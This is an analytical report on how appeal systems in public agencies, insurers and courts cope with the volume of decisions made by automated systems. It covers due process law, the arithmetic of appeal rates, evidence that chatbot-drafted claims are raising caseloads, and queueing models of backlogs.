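# Designing appeal capacity when automated systems make millions of consequential decisions

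## Mass decisions, appeals and the right to contest an automated decision

Public agencies and large companies decide enormous numbers of individual cases under common rules, such as who is too disabled to work, who may stay as a refugee, and whose account breaks the terms of service. This is usually called mass adjudication. In the United States, federal agencies decide more cases than all the ordinary federal courts combined, as Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues noted in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*. People who think a decision is wrong can usually ask for a review. As long as officials made the decisions, initial decisions and reviews both depended on limited staff time, so neither could grow much faster than the other.

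Once an agency has a system that reads and decides applications, the next hundred thousand decisions cost very little, but each appeal still takes hours of a reviewer's time. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, while the same government is cutting its expert staff. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a consequential decision, even when an official signs it off, so the 445 may include uses where the system does not decide alone.

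A first-instance decision is the original decision on a case, made by an official or an automated system before any review. It is adverse if it refuses or takes away something. An appeal is a request by the affected person for someone else to check the decision or decide the case again. A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 first-instance decisions a year, 30,000 of them adverse. If one in ten adverse decisions is appealed, the appeal rate is 10% and the agency's receipts, the appeals that arrive, are 3,000 a year. At three hours each, they need 9,000 hours of review. If the reviewers have 10,000 hours available, utilisation, the share of available review time that incoming appeals take up, is 90%.

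If software raises output to a million decisions a year and the refusal and appeal rates stay the same, receipts rise to 30,000 and the work to 90,000 hours. The same reviewers can finish about 3,300 appeals. These are the year's disposals, which include concessions and withdrawals as well as decisions. The other 26,700 join the backlog, which official statistics call the open or pending caseload. Even if the software refused half as many people, the same appeal rate would produce 15,000 appeals, five times the old number.

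The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals, and nobody observes it directly. Agencies tend to publish the reversal rate instead, which is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the original decision in the appellant's favour. It covers only people who appealed and got an answer. A reviewer who does not settle a case can remand it, which means sending it back to an earlier stage for a new decision. In quality review, the institution checks a sample of decisions that it picks itself, whether or not anyone has complained. These checks may reveal a shared fault, which is one defect in a rule, dataset or model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way.

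Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes contestation as a credible second look that combines accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. A right of appeal offers little redress to someone whose rent is due this month if appeals take several years to be heard.

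### Four appeal ladders

Institutions with long experience of mass appeals use several levels of review. The higher levels generally cost more per case than the lower ones, and the system depends on most people not appealing to them.

A claim for US Social Security disability benefits begins in a state office called Disability Determination Services, where an examiner and a medical team decide it on behalf of the federal Social Security Administration. A claimant who loses has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, in which a different examiner and medical team at the same office review the file and any new evidence, as AARP explains in *How long will I wait for a Social Security disability hearing?*. The next stage is a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency employee who decides independently and can question the claimant and expert witnesses. After that, the Appeals Council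 can refuse to take the case, decide it, or remand it to a judge. The Council may also take up a judge's decision on its own initiative within 60 days, according to the Social Security Administration's *Summary of Administrative Review Process* (2023). A claimant who is still dissatisfied can sue in a federal district court.

The agency describes its internal stages as informal and non-adversarial, and claimants may submit new information at each, but the process is slow. AARP gives average waits of about 6½ months for the first decision, around six for reconsideration and 8½ for a hearing (as of December 2025). These waits total about 21 months, not counting the time people take to file.

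US immigration cases follow a more contentious process, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia described in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). An immigration judge, who works inside the Justice Department, hears the government's case for removal and the person's case for staying. The person may have a lawyer, but the government does not pay for one, and only 33% of people in removal proceedings in 2024 had representation. The loser has 30 days to get a notice of appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. A new rule cuts this to 10 days for most rulings from 17 December 2026, The Rio Times reported in *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026).

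The Board first screens for defects that allow summary dismissal, such as lateness or failure to give any reason for appealing. A single member then usually decides the case on the papers, and can affirm without an opinion or issue a short order that affirms, modifies or remands. Cases that call for a precedent, or in which the judge got a fact clearly wrong, can go to a panel of three. The last step is a petition to a federal court of appeals within 30 days. The court can review a removal order only if the person has used up the administrative remedies available as of right, so someone who misses the Board's deadline will normally lose the chance of court review too.

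US veterans' claims have had a different shape since 2019, when the Veterans Appeals Improvement and Modernization Act of 2017 took effect. An official in a regional office of the Department of Veterans Affairs decides the claim and rates the disability. A veteran who disagrees then chooses among lanes, generally within a year:

- A higher-level review, in which a more senior official looks again at the same evidence and accepts nothing new.
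- A supplemental claim, which goes back to the regional level with new and relevant evidence.
- An appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals in Washington, where a veterans law judge decides on the existing record, with added evidence or after a hearing, as the veteran prefers.

A veteran can appeal the Board's decision within 120 days to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, a specialised federal court, and from there to the Federal Circuit, mainly on questions of law. A veteran who loses in one lane can often enter another and, by acting within the year, keep the original date from which payment runs. This helps claimants, but it also allows one adverse decision to produce several rounds of review.

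In the United Kingdom, an official at the Department for Work and Pensions decides a benefit claim, and the claimant normally has a month to request a "mandatory reconsideration" by another official in the same department. Only then can the claimant appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is part of the courts system, not the department. In disability cases, a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability usually hear the appeal and decide the facts afresh. Further appeals on points of law go, with permission, to the Upper Tribunal and then to the Court of Appeal.

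Asylum cases skip the reconsideration stage. If a Home Office caseworker refuses a claim, an applicant who is in the country generally has 14 days to appeal to the immigration and asylum chamber of the First-tier Tribunal. Further appeals follow the same kind of route, to the Upper Tribunal on points of law and then to the Court of Appeal. In August 2025 the government announced plans to hand asylum appeals to a new body of adjudicators.

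These systems differ most in how early a case leaves the institution that decided it. A British benefit claimant reaches an outside tribunal on the second appeal, and an asylum seeker on the first. A Social Security claimant stays within the agency through three reviews, although the judge at the second decides independently. This difference matters for automated decisions because an internal reviewer who works from the same data and guidance can catch an error in one case but has little reason to question the guidance.

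### Two ideas of fair procedure

The ladders reflect an idea of fairness that American courts took from civil litigation. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had stopped some recipients' welfare payments and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first. It said recipients must get notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses, permission to bring a lawyer if they could find one, and an impartial decision-maker who rules on the record and explains the result. The stated purpose was accuracy, on the reasoning that an agency will make fewer mistakes if people can argue back.

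Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court asked how much of this the Constitution requires in any given setting. George Eldridge had lost disability benefits on the strength of a questionnaire and medical reports, with a hearing to follow later. Courts were now to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful loss under existing procedures together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. Economists read this as an inequality. An extra safeguard is worth having when

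$$\Delta p \times L > c$$

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a wrongful decision, L the harm that a wrongful decision does, and c the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose a hearing costs $800 and lowers the risk of error from 10% to 6%. It pays for itself if a wrongful loss does more than $20,000 of harm. The Court itself put no numbers into the test, and it decided that Eldridge could wait for his hearing.

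Δp was clearly hard to determine in the case itself, where the parties could put the reversal rate at 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions or at 3.3% overall. The formula also treats c as a fixed cost per case, but when reviewers are scarce, each hearing also lengthens the wait for everyone behind it in the queue.

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied benefit agencies in the early 1970s, thought it was a mistake to start with hearings and appeals. These protect people who push hard, know the programme's rules and can build a case from evidence, or who have help from someone who can. Few welfare claimants fitted that description. Mashaw's alternative, which he called the "management side" of due process, puts the duty on the agency. It sets concrete standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continually audits its decisions against them, and responds to recurring failures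 with training, money or staff. The agency treats a wrong decision as a defect it must find, even if the person affected never complains. In 1975, Judge Henry Friendly suggested another alternative, an "investigatory model" in which the decision-maker gathers the facts instead of the parties.

*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, September 2026) gives the clearest account of the current state of the argument. It deals mainly with American civil courts, where a bank or landlord with a lawyer typically faces a debtor or tenant without one. Such defendants already have most of the *Goldberg* protections on paper but cannot use them. The paper proposes "mediated adversarialism", which keeps a hearing at the centre and adds Friendly's active judge and Mashaw's active institution.

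Marcus and colleagues argue for keeping the hearing even if management finds more errors, because a procedure has purposes besides accuracy. People with something to lose have an interest in telling their story and choosing what to contest, and even an excellent audit programme does not give them that opportunity. Managerial tools can also limit it. A structured form, for example, draws out the legally relevant facts but leaves litigants less freedom in how they tell them. Active judging is limited by time, since a judge with a crowded list has too little of it to investigate each case.

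For legal support, the three scholars cite *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which the Supreme Court considered a father jailed for unpaid child support. The Court held that he had no right to a state-paid lawyer but still found the hearing defective. Substitute safeguards could have sufficed, such as notice that ability to pay was the critical issue, a form to bring out his finances, a chance to respond, and an express finding on whether he could pay. Someone has to design, test and update such a form, so the case is at least one precedent for treating management as part of due process. By the scholars' own account, however, no court has yet used *Turner* to impose a particular duty of this sort beyond what the justices prescribed for child support.

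There is also less evidence that management works in practice than its appeal in theory would suggest. Ames and colleagues tested a quality-review programme at the Board of Veterans' Appeals and found that the cases it checked fared no better afterwards than the cases it did not. This makes it hard to argue that an agency may reduce appeals because it has an audit team, although one failed programme does not refute Mashaw, who asked for much more than spot checks on drafts. The budget for an automated system has to cover both reviewers to answer the people who complain and staff to look for the errors that nobody complains about.

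### What the law requires when a machine decides

Legislation on automated decisions mostly follows *Goldberg* in giving rights to individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. The EU Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data. Changes to the GDPR were still heading into negotiations in October 2026, White reported in *EU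 member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds a requirement that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and override or stop them. This requirement is not yet in force. For the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those used for credit assessment and recruitment, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them. It appears to fall under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which did not move, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte noted in *Digital Omnibus AI*. But because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is doubtful whether people can rely on it before December 2027.

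Online platforms have had firmer duties since February 2024. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to run a free complaints system for decisions such as content removals and account suspensions, and bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Article 21 lets users take disputes to a certified outside body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

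Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

The United States has no general federal statute on contesting automated decisions. The due process cases bind government. A 2025 White House budget office memorandum (M-25-21) also tells agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for high-impact AI. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans or, in many cases, to offer an appeal to a human who can overturn them instead. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its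 much-postponed 2024 AI act with a narrower law that also starts on 1 January 2027 and provides for human review where commercially reasonable.

None of these laws sets a staffing level for review. The closest is Article 14, which requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. The laws also set few time limits. Under the GDPR, a company has one month, extendable by two, to tell a person what it has done about a request. The outside bodies under Article 21 have 90 days, or up to 180 in complex disputes, but a platform's own complaints team need only be "timely". A deadline also doesn't provide the staff needed to meet it. The regulations that the District Court set out give a single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals 90 days from completion of the record to decide an appeal, yet the government cited an overwhelming backlog in defending its 2026 rule. American judges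 have been reluctant to impose deadlines themselves. In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), the Supreme Court threw out the time limits that a lower court had ordered for disability reconsiderations and hearings in Vermont, because Congress had considered such limits and repeatedly declined to enact them.

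## How decisions turn into appeals, and what AI-written appeals change

To have enough reviewers, an agency must forecast how many appeals it will receive. This was easy for the hypothetical agency above because its refusal and appeal rates stayed the same regardless of volume. Real rates change, sometimes by a factor of two or more within a decade, and people can now use chatbots to draft legal documents, which may raise the appeal rate.

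### The arithmetic of appeals

Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, a July report for the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in London, write the number of appeals as a product:

$$A = R \times f \times p$$

In the equation A = R × f × p, A is the number of appeals received in a period, R is the number of initial requests, f is the refusal rate (refusals divided by requests) and p is the appeal rate (appeals divided by refusals). The equation is therefore true by definition. It can show whether a rise in appeals came from more requests, a higher refusal rate or a higher appeal rate, but it can't explain why any of these increased.

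The factors multiply, so their effects don't simply add up. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the change in ln A gives each factor's share of the growth:

$$1 = \frac{\Delta \ln R}{\Delta \ln A} + \frac{\Delta \ln f}{\Delta \ln A} + \frac{\Delta \ln p}{\Delta \ln A}$$

The IFS report applies this to special educational needs in England, where parents can ask the local council to assess whether a child should have a legally binding support plan. Requests rose from 55,235 in 2016–17 to 162,702 in 2025–26, and appeals to the tribunal rose from 4,277 to 29,446. Councils refused about 30% of requests in both years. But many appeals dispute the contents of a plan or the school it names, so Rizzotti and Tomlinson drop f and divide appeals by all requests instead of by refusals. By that measure, the appeal rate rose from 7.7% to 18.1%.

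Requests therefore grew by a factor of 2.95 and appeals by a factor of 6.88. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in requests accounts for 56% of the growth in appeals (ln 2.95 / ln 6.88 = 1.080 / 1.929). The appeal rate, which grew by a factor of 2.34, accounts for the other 44%.

Appeals rose by about 25,200. If only requests had grown, there would have been about 12,600 appeals in total, and if only the appeal rate had grown, about 10,000. Added together, those separate increases account for some 14,000 of the extra appeals. The other 11,000 arose because a higher rate applied to more requests, so simple subtraction can't assign them to either factor. The logarithmic method divides the whole increase, including this joint part, between the two factors according to how fast each grew.

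The ratio would rise if councils wrote poorer plans or named unsuitable schools, so the 44% doesn't show that parents have become more litigious. Rizzotti and Tomlinson also point out that families who appeal almost always get at least part of what they want, which may encourage others to try.

For asylum they add a fourth factor, d, the number of decisions the Home Office takes in a period divided by the number of new claims:

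$$A = R \times d \times f \times p$$

Here f is the share of decisions that are refusals. More claims accounted for 69.1% of the growth in appeals between 2016 and 2025 (the report's main text gives the starting year as 2017), faster decisions for 35.4%, and a higher appeal rate for 6.2%. The refusal rate fell, contributing −10.7%.

The asylum appeal rate is a rough measure. The tribunal's count of appeals includes some dependants and some people whose protection the Home Office has withdrawn, while the count of refusals covers only main applicants, so the rate can exceed 100%. The figures also compare events in the same year and don't follow individual cases from claim to appeal.

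An automated system that speeds up decisions can increase appeals even if the refusal and appeal rates stay the same. The Home Office slowed its asylum decisions in 2020 and made fewer in 2021 than in any other year since 2010. From 2023 it worked through the accumulated claims at a record pace, and more appeals followed. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 applications a year and refuses 40% of them, and half of those refused appeal. That makes 10,000 appeals. If new software also clears 50,000 old applications in a single year, decisions double and appeals rise to 20,000. The next year they fall back to 10,000. Rizzotti and Tomlinson expect asylum appeals to ease in the same way once the Home Office has caught up.

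### Why most people stop at a refusal

In both IFS cases the appeal rate describes people who have a lot to lose. In most other settings it is far lower. A rough condition for appealing is

$$q \times B > C$$

where q is the chance of winning as the person sees it, B what a win would be worth to them, and C the money, time and strain of getting there. Many people never get as far as weighing this up, because they don't know that they can appeal. Only 40% of American consumers think they have a legal right to take a health insurer's refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, according to a survey by the health policy research group KFF that MedCity News (2025) reported.

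Those who do know may have only a month to appeal or, in most US immigration cases, soon just ten days. In that time they have to understand the refusal, find the right form and often get a letter from a doctor or employer. This is harder for someone who is ill, moving between addresses or working in a second language. In disability cases, the condition that entitles a person to the benefit can also stop them from claiming it. It is plausible that some of the strongest cases are never appealed for these reasons, but statistics on appeals can't show it.

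Help lowers C and improves q, but it is scarce, and in the ordinary civil courts it is expensive. Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court justice who reviewed those courts in 2016, found that lawyers' fees and the risk of paying the other side's costs kept out people with small and moderate claims. He returned to that finding in *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026) when asking what chatbots would do. British tribunals are cheaper and people can represent themselves, so delay may be the bigger deterrent there. Early in 2026, a social security appeal took 35 weeks on average and an immigration or asylum appeal took 61. Waits this long will lead some people to give up or never start.

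The best British evidence on who drops out concerns personal independence payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age. Rizzotti and Tomlinson show that applications rose by 9% between 2019–20 and 2025–26, while appeals fell by 8%. Appeals fell even though the benefits department refused a larger share of applicants at the start and a larger share of those who asked it to reconsider. Fewer people asked for reconsideration, and the share of those refused at that stage who went on to the tribunal fell from 52% to 44%. Of everyone who asks for reconsideration, 30–40% are refused and go no further.

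Nobody knows how people who stopped before reaching the tribunal would have done there. Some will have had weak cases, but others would have won, so an agency can't conclude from a falling appeal rate that its decisions have improved.

### Denied health insurance claims

Appeal rates can be very low, as in American health insurance. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers that sell plans on the public marketplaces must report their claim denials and the resulting appeals. In 2024, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. That is fewer than 1,000 appeals and fewer than 340 reversals for every 100,000 denials.

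Small stakes explain part of this. With a one-in-three chance of success, appealing a $300 bill has an expected value of about $100, which few people will think worth several phone calls and a letter. A doctor's office can also correct a billing code and resubmit the claim, which settles the dispute without an appeal. KFF found that administrative reasons accounted for 25% of denials of in-network claims (from doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer), missing approvals or referrals for 9%, and lack of medical necessity for only 5%. The largest category, at 36%, was "Other", which gives a patient very little to argue against.

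The denial rate f also varies widely among insurers, from 3% to 36% of in-network claims in 2024. If two insurers at these extremes each handled a million claims and patients appealed 0.5% of denials, one would receive 150 appeals and the other 1,800.

Very few people use the second stage, a review by someone outside the insurer. KFF counted 5,000 of these external appeals in 2023, equal to 3% of the internal appeals that had failed. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (Lo, Long and colleagues, 2025), KFF originally reported that insurers upheld 56% of denials appealed internally that year, so patients appear to have done worse in 2024. The federal government has since corrected the 2023 data and KFF has updated its analysis, so the apparent drop in patients' success may partly reflect the correction.

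People do appeal more when treatment depends on it. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, insurers often require approval before patients receive care. A separate KFF analysis found that patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. These patients are waiting for an operation or a nursing home place, and their doctors have a reason to help them appeal.

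The role of algorithms in these denials is less clear than public debate suggests, because the marketplace data don't identify denials in which software played a part. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a system at Cigna flagged claims whose treatment codes did not match approved diagnoses, and that company doctors then rejected them in batches. The doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the tool was simple sorting technology and not AI, but that distinction doesn't matter to a patient who wanted someone to read the file.

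A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its review. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the software caused the increase. Families of deceased patients have sued the parent company, UnitedHealth, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need such care. They allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time and that the company counts on only about 0.2% of patients to appeal. The 90% figure is based on denials that were reversed, so it is weak evidence about the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed.

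It is well established that insurers use software to sort, flag and predict, and that doctors have sometimes approved its output without reading the file. There are no public figures for how many denials the software causes or how often it is wrong.

The low appeal rate matters more for capacity than the cause of the denials does. An insurer that staffs its appeals department for fewer than 1% of denials would need at least five times as many reviewers if the rate reached 5%, even though 95% of denials would still go unappealed.

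### Chatbots and rising caseloads

A chatbot reduces C more than any reform of appeal forms has. It can explain a refusal letter, find the deadline and turn a rambling account of a grievance into something a court will accept. Briggs tested this and judged the result good enough for an unrepresented person to start a court case, for little more than the court's fee. He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims. Chatbots may also raise a person's estimate of q, with or without good reason.

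Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, has made the most confident claim that AI is already increasing caseloads. Its cases rose from a little over 30,000 a year to about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and early in 2026 it expected between 50,000 and 55,000 for 2025–26. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said that "the only reasonable inference which can be drawn" was that AI was the principal cause. Tomlinson and Meers (2026) quote his speech in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, but reply that it is not yet clear whether AI is responsible, where, or to what extent.

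The Commission's own figures give some reason for caution about Hatcher's explanation. The largest proportional increase, roughly a third, came in 2023–24, but he described the disruption as becoming clear only during 2025. Chatbots were available in 2023, so he may still be right about the earlier rise, but they usually wouldn't have their largest effect before the disruption became clear.

UK employment tribunals are under similar pressure. They received 50,000 single claims (those brought by one worker) in 2025–26 and finished 26,000, according to Ministry of Justice figures quoted in Harris's *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow*. *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that receipts in April to June 2026 were 28% higher than a year before, but that employment judges say the evidence that AI is making claims more complex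 is anecdotal. In June the tribunals issued guidance stressing the high bar for interim relief, an emergency order that protects a dismissed worker until the full hearing. Dino (2026), in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*, attributes the guidance to judges' efforts to ease the backlog. Harris expects the Employment Rights Act 2025 to bring a further surge whether or not people use AI.

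These are first claims against employers, not appeals against official decisions, so the refusal rate doesn't affect their number. But they show how quickly a caseload can grow when people can bring a case themselves.

Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes them on to banks and credit bureaus, nearly doubled from about 1.7 million in 2023 to more than 3 million in 2024. Most were about credit reports, and credit repair companies were sending template letters in bulk long before chatbots existed. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared word patterns before and after ChatGPT's release and estimated that AI helped write about 18% of the text in CFPB complaints by late 2024. They could not measure how many people complained only because AI was available.

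### Testing the claim on judicial review

Judicial review offers a better test because judges sort the cases early. A person asks the High Court in England and Wales to rule that a public body acted unlawfully. A judge must first give permission for the claim to proceed, usually decides this without a hearing, and refuses if the claim isn't arguable. The judge can also certify a hopeless claim as "totally without merit", which prevents the claimant from asking again at a hearing.

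Applications for judicial review have risen sharply. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 in the first half of 2026 and double that to project 5,260 for the year, which would be 44% more than the 3,647 in 2025. (They give 36%, which is the difference divided by the average of the two years.) The growth is fastest in the "civil (other)" category, which includes housing, planning and social security. The Administrative Court's *Admin Court User Group Meeting Minutes* (2026) put all claims received in the past year at about 5,500, up from just under 4,000. Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the court, told the meeting that the court suspected people without lawyers were using AI to help file claims.

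The suspicion that AI generates extra claims comes from what judges see every day. In the Administrative Court's *Combined User Group Meeting* (2026), Mrs Justice Hill described a deputy judge who dealt with 40 cases in a fortnight without meeting a single represented claimant. AI had clearly helped with many of them, if not all. But some of those 40 people would have filed a handwritten claim three years ago. A chatbot's style in a document shows that the claimant used one, but not that they wouldn't have filed without it.

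Guy and Tomlinson suggest looking at the permission stage. If chatbots are producing claims that a lawyer would have advised against, we would expect judges to refuse permission for a larger share of applications. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* for the end of 2025 can be compared with the previous year's bulletin (Ministry of Justice, 2025), because both describe a calendar year's applications at the same early point.

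| | Applications made in 2024 | Applications made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| Reached the permission stage | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| Permission granted, at least in part | 310 | 320 |
| Permission refused | 660 | 920 |
| Totally without merit | 120 (10%) | 190 (13%) |

About 300 more cases reached the permission stage in 2025 than in 2024, but judges granted permission in only about 10 more and refused it in about 260 more. At the 2024 grant rate, judges would have granted permission in roughly 395 of the 2025 cases instead of 320. A few claimants succeeded on a second attempt, 27 from 2024 and 35 from 2025, but this hardly changes the result. Judges therefore found most of the additional claims unarguable.

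The ratio of grants to refusals of permission did not fall further in the first half of 2026. Among applications made from January to March, judges granted permission in 42 cases and refused it in 123 (Legal Futures, *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*, 2026). For April to June, they granted it in 53 and refused it in 130 (Smulian, *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications*, 2026). Together, that is about 38 grants for every 100 refusals, compared with 35 for applications made in 2025 and 47 for those made in 2024. The ratio may change because these are only the cases that judges reached quickly, but applications kept rising without an obvious further loss of quality.

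The permission test also misses some well-founded claims, because public bodies often concede them before a judge considers permission. The table could therefore understate a rise in good claims. The share of hopeless claims has also changed less than the comparison with 2024 suggests, since the Ministry of Justice put it at 11% for 2023. People without lawyers have always found it harder to plead an arguable case, so more claims from them would push the refusal rate up even if chatbots improved each claim.

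The IFS identity points to another weakness in the AI explanation, which is that nobody has counted the decisions that people are challenging. Immigration and other civil applications were both double their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. The Home Office had been deciding asylum claims quickly, and more decisions give more people something to challenge. Councils under financial strain may also be refusing more people help with housing or schooling. AI probably accounts for part of the increase, since many judges report seeing it and the timing fits closely, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

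### Unmet need or cheap paper

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, sees the rise in judicial review claims as good news. According to Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly*, the society's president said the rise showed how important it is for communities to hold public bodies to account, and pointed to education, housing and homelessness cases. On this view, the old caseload was too low because people with good cases could not afford a lawyer or didn't know that their problem was a legal one, and now they have help. Tomlinson and Meers similarly say that AI-driven demand, if it proves real, may be a symptom of how hard the courts were to use before.

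A chatbot drafts a claim in seconds, but managers and judges take longer "by orders of magnitude" to read and answer it, as Briggs put it. In February 2026, lawyers at the Administrative Court in Leeds reported that AI-written submissions were adding to the time they needed to prepare cases and the time judges needed to decide them (Administrative Court, 2026). By October, the court was also warning that urgent applications were putting significant pressure on judges and staff, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Administrative Court publishes 2026 judicial review guide and issues new practice statement*.

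Both accounts can be true of the same caseload. When C falls, appeals with a smaller q × B start to seem worthwhile. Some new appellants have a weak case (low q), while others have a strong case about a small sum (low B), such as the patient with the $300 bill. We should therefore expect the success rate to fall even if many new appellants are right, so the number of successful appeals is a better guide to whether unmet need is coming forward. In judicial review that number has barely changed so far, which supports the pessimists' account. An insurer's appeals department could easily see it rise, because so few patients with a good case have ever appealed.

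AI-written appeals don't help everyone equally. Briggs had in mind a complainant with "reasonable computer skills", but people who are seriously ill, have no internet access or read with difficulty may be no more likely to appeal than before. If more appeals from others make them wait longer, they are worse off.

Longer appeals add to the work, just as more appeals do. The hypothetical agency needed 9,000 hours of review a year and had 10,000. If chatbots raise its appeal rate from 10% to 15% and make each file take 20% longer to review, the same number of decisions will produce 4,500 appeals at 3.6 hours each, or 16,200 hours of work. The workload would grow by 80%, although the number of appeals would grow by only 50%.

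The Fair Work Commission is changing its forms to ask whether an applicant used AI. Some applicants won't answer honestly, and the answers won't show whether those who used AI would have applied without it. But if the Commission also records who had a lawyer and how each case ended, it can compare outcomes for unrepresented applicants who used AI with outcomes for those who didn't. No court or tribunal yet publishes figures that allow this comparison.

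## How backlogs grow and why they are hard to clear

With longer and more frequent appeals, the hypothetical agency needs 16,200 hours of review each year but has only 10,000. At 3.6 hours per appeal, its reviewers finish about 2,780 of the 4,500 that arrive. The other 1,720 are still waiting when the next year's 4,500 start to arrive.

### The arithmetic of a queue

If N is the backlog at the start of a period, A the number of appeals received during it and D the number of disposals, the next period starts with a backlog of

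$$N_{t+1} = N_t + A_t - D_t$$

The backlog at the US Social Security Administration's hearing offices grew during the first ten months of fiscal year 2026 because the offices received more cases than they disposed of. They began the year, in October 2025, with 278,526 cases pending, according to the agency's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026). By the end of July 2026, they had received 431,983 more and disposed of 348,237, which left 362,272 pending.

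A backlog can grow even while receipts fall and disposals rise. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the UK's immigration and asylum tribunal had 21% fewer receipts and 30% more disposals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier. But the tribunal still received 22,000 appeals and finished 17,000, so the backlog grew by about 5,000.

A second equation connects the backlog to the wait. If 100 appeals arrive every week and each stays in the system for 30 weeks, there will be 3,000 in the system at any time. Turned round, this gives the average wait W:

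$$W = \frac{N}{D}$$

This is Little's law, named after John Little, who published a general proof in 1961. It holds for averages regardless of the order in which reviewers take cases, but only in a steady state, where cases arrive and close at roughly the same rate over time.

Social Security's hearing offices came close to that state in July 2026, when they received 41,763 cases and disposed of 42,148. At July's pace of 1,756 disposals per working day, clearing the 362,272 pending cases would take 206 working days, or about 300 calendar days. The cases they closed that month had taken 275 days on average, which is reasonably close to that estimate for a queue that had only just stopped growing.

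### Why a nearly full system recovers slowly

An agency with enough reviewers on average will still have a queue, because appeals don't arrive evenly. Reviewers who run out of work in a quiet week can't save the spare hours for a busy one. The higher the utilisation, the fewer quiet hours there are in which to catch up. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles appeals that arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies widely around an average of s. The average wait before the reviewer picks up a case is then

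$$W_q = s \times \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}$$

where ρ is utilisation. As ρ approaches 100%, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table applies this to three-hour appeals, and also gives the wait when six reviewers share one queue, which is about the size of the hypothetical agency's team. The last column assumes that the same team, which can finish 3,333 appeals a year, receives a sudden batch of 1,000 extra appeals.

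| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, six reviewers | Time to work off 1,000 extra appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 working hours | 0.1 working hours | 7 months |
| 80% | 12 | 1.3 | 1.5 years |
| 90% | 27 | 3.7 | 3 years |
| 95% | 57 | 8.7 | 6 years |
| 99% | 297 | 49 | 30 years |

Waits of a year or more in a large tribunal come from long periods in which appeals arrived faster than it could decide them. Ordinary random variation can't explain such waits, because with six reviewers at 90% utilisation, people wait only about half a working day.

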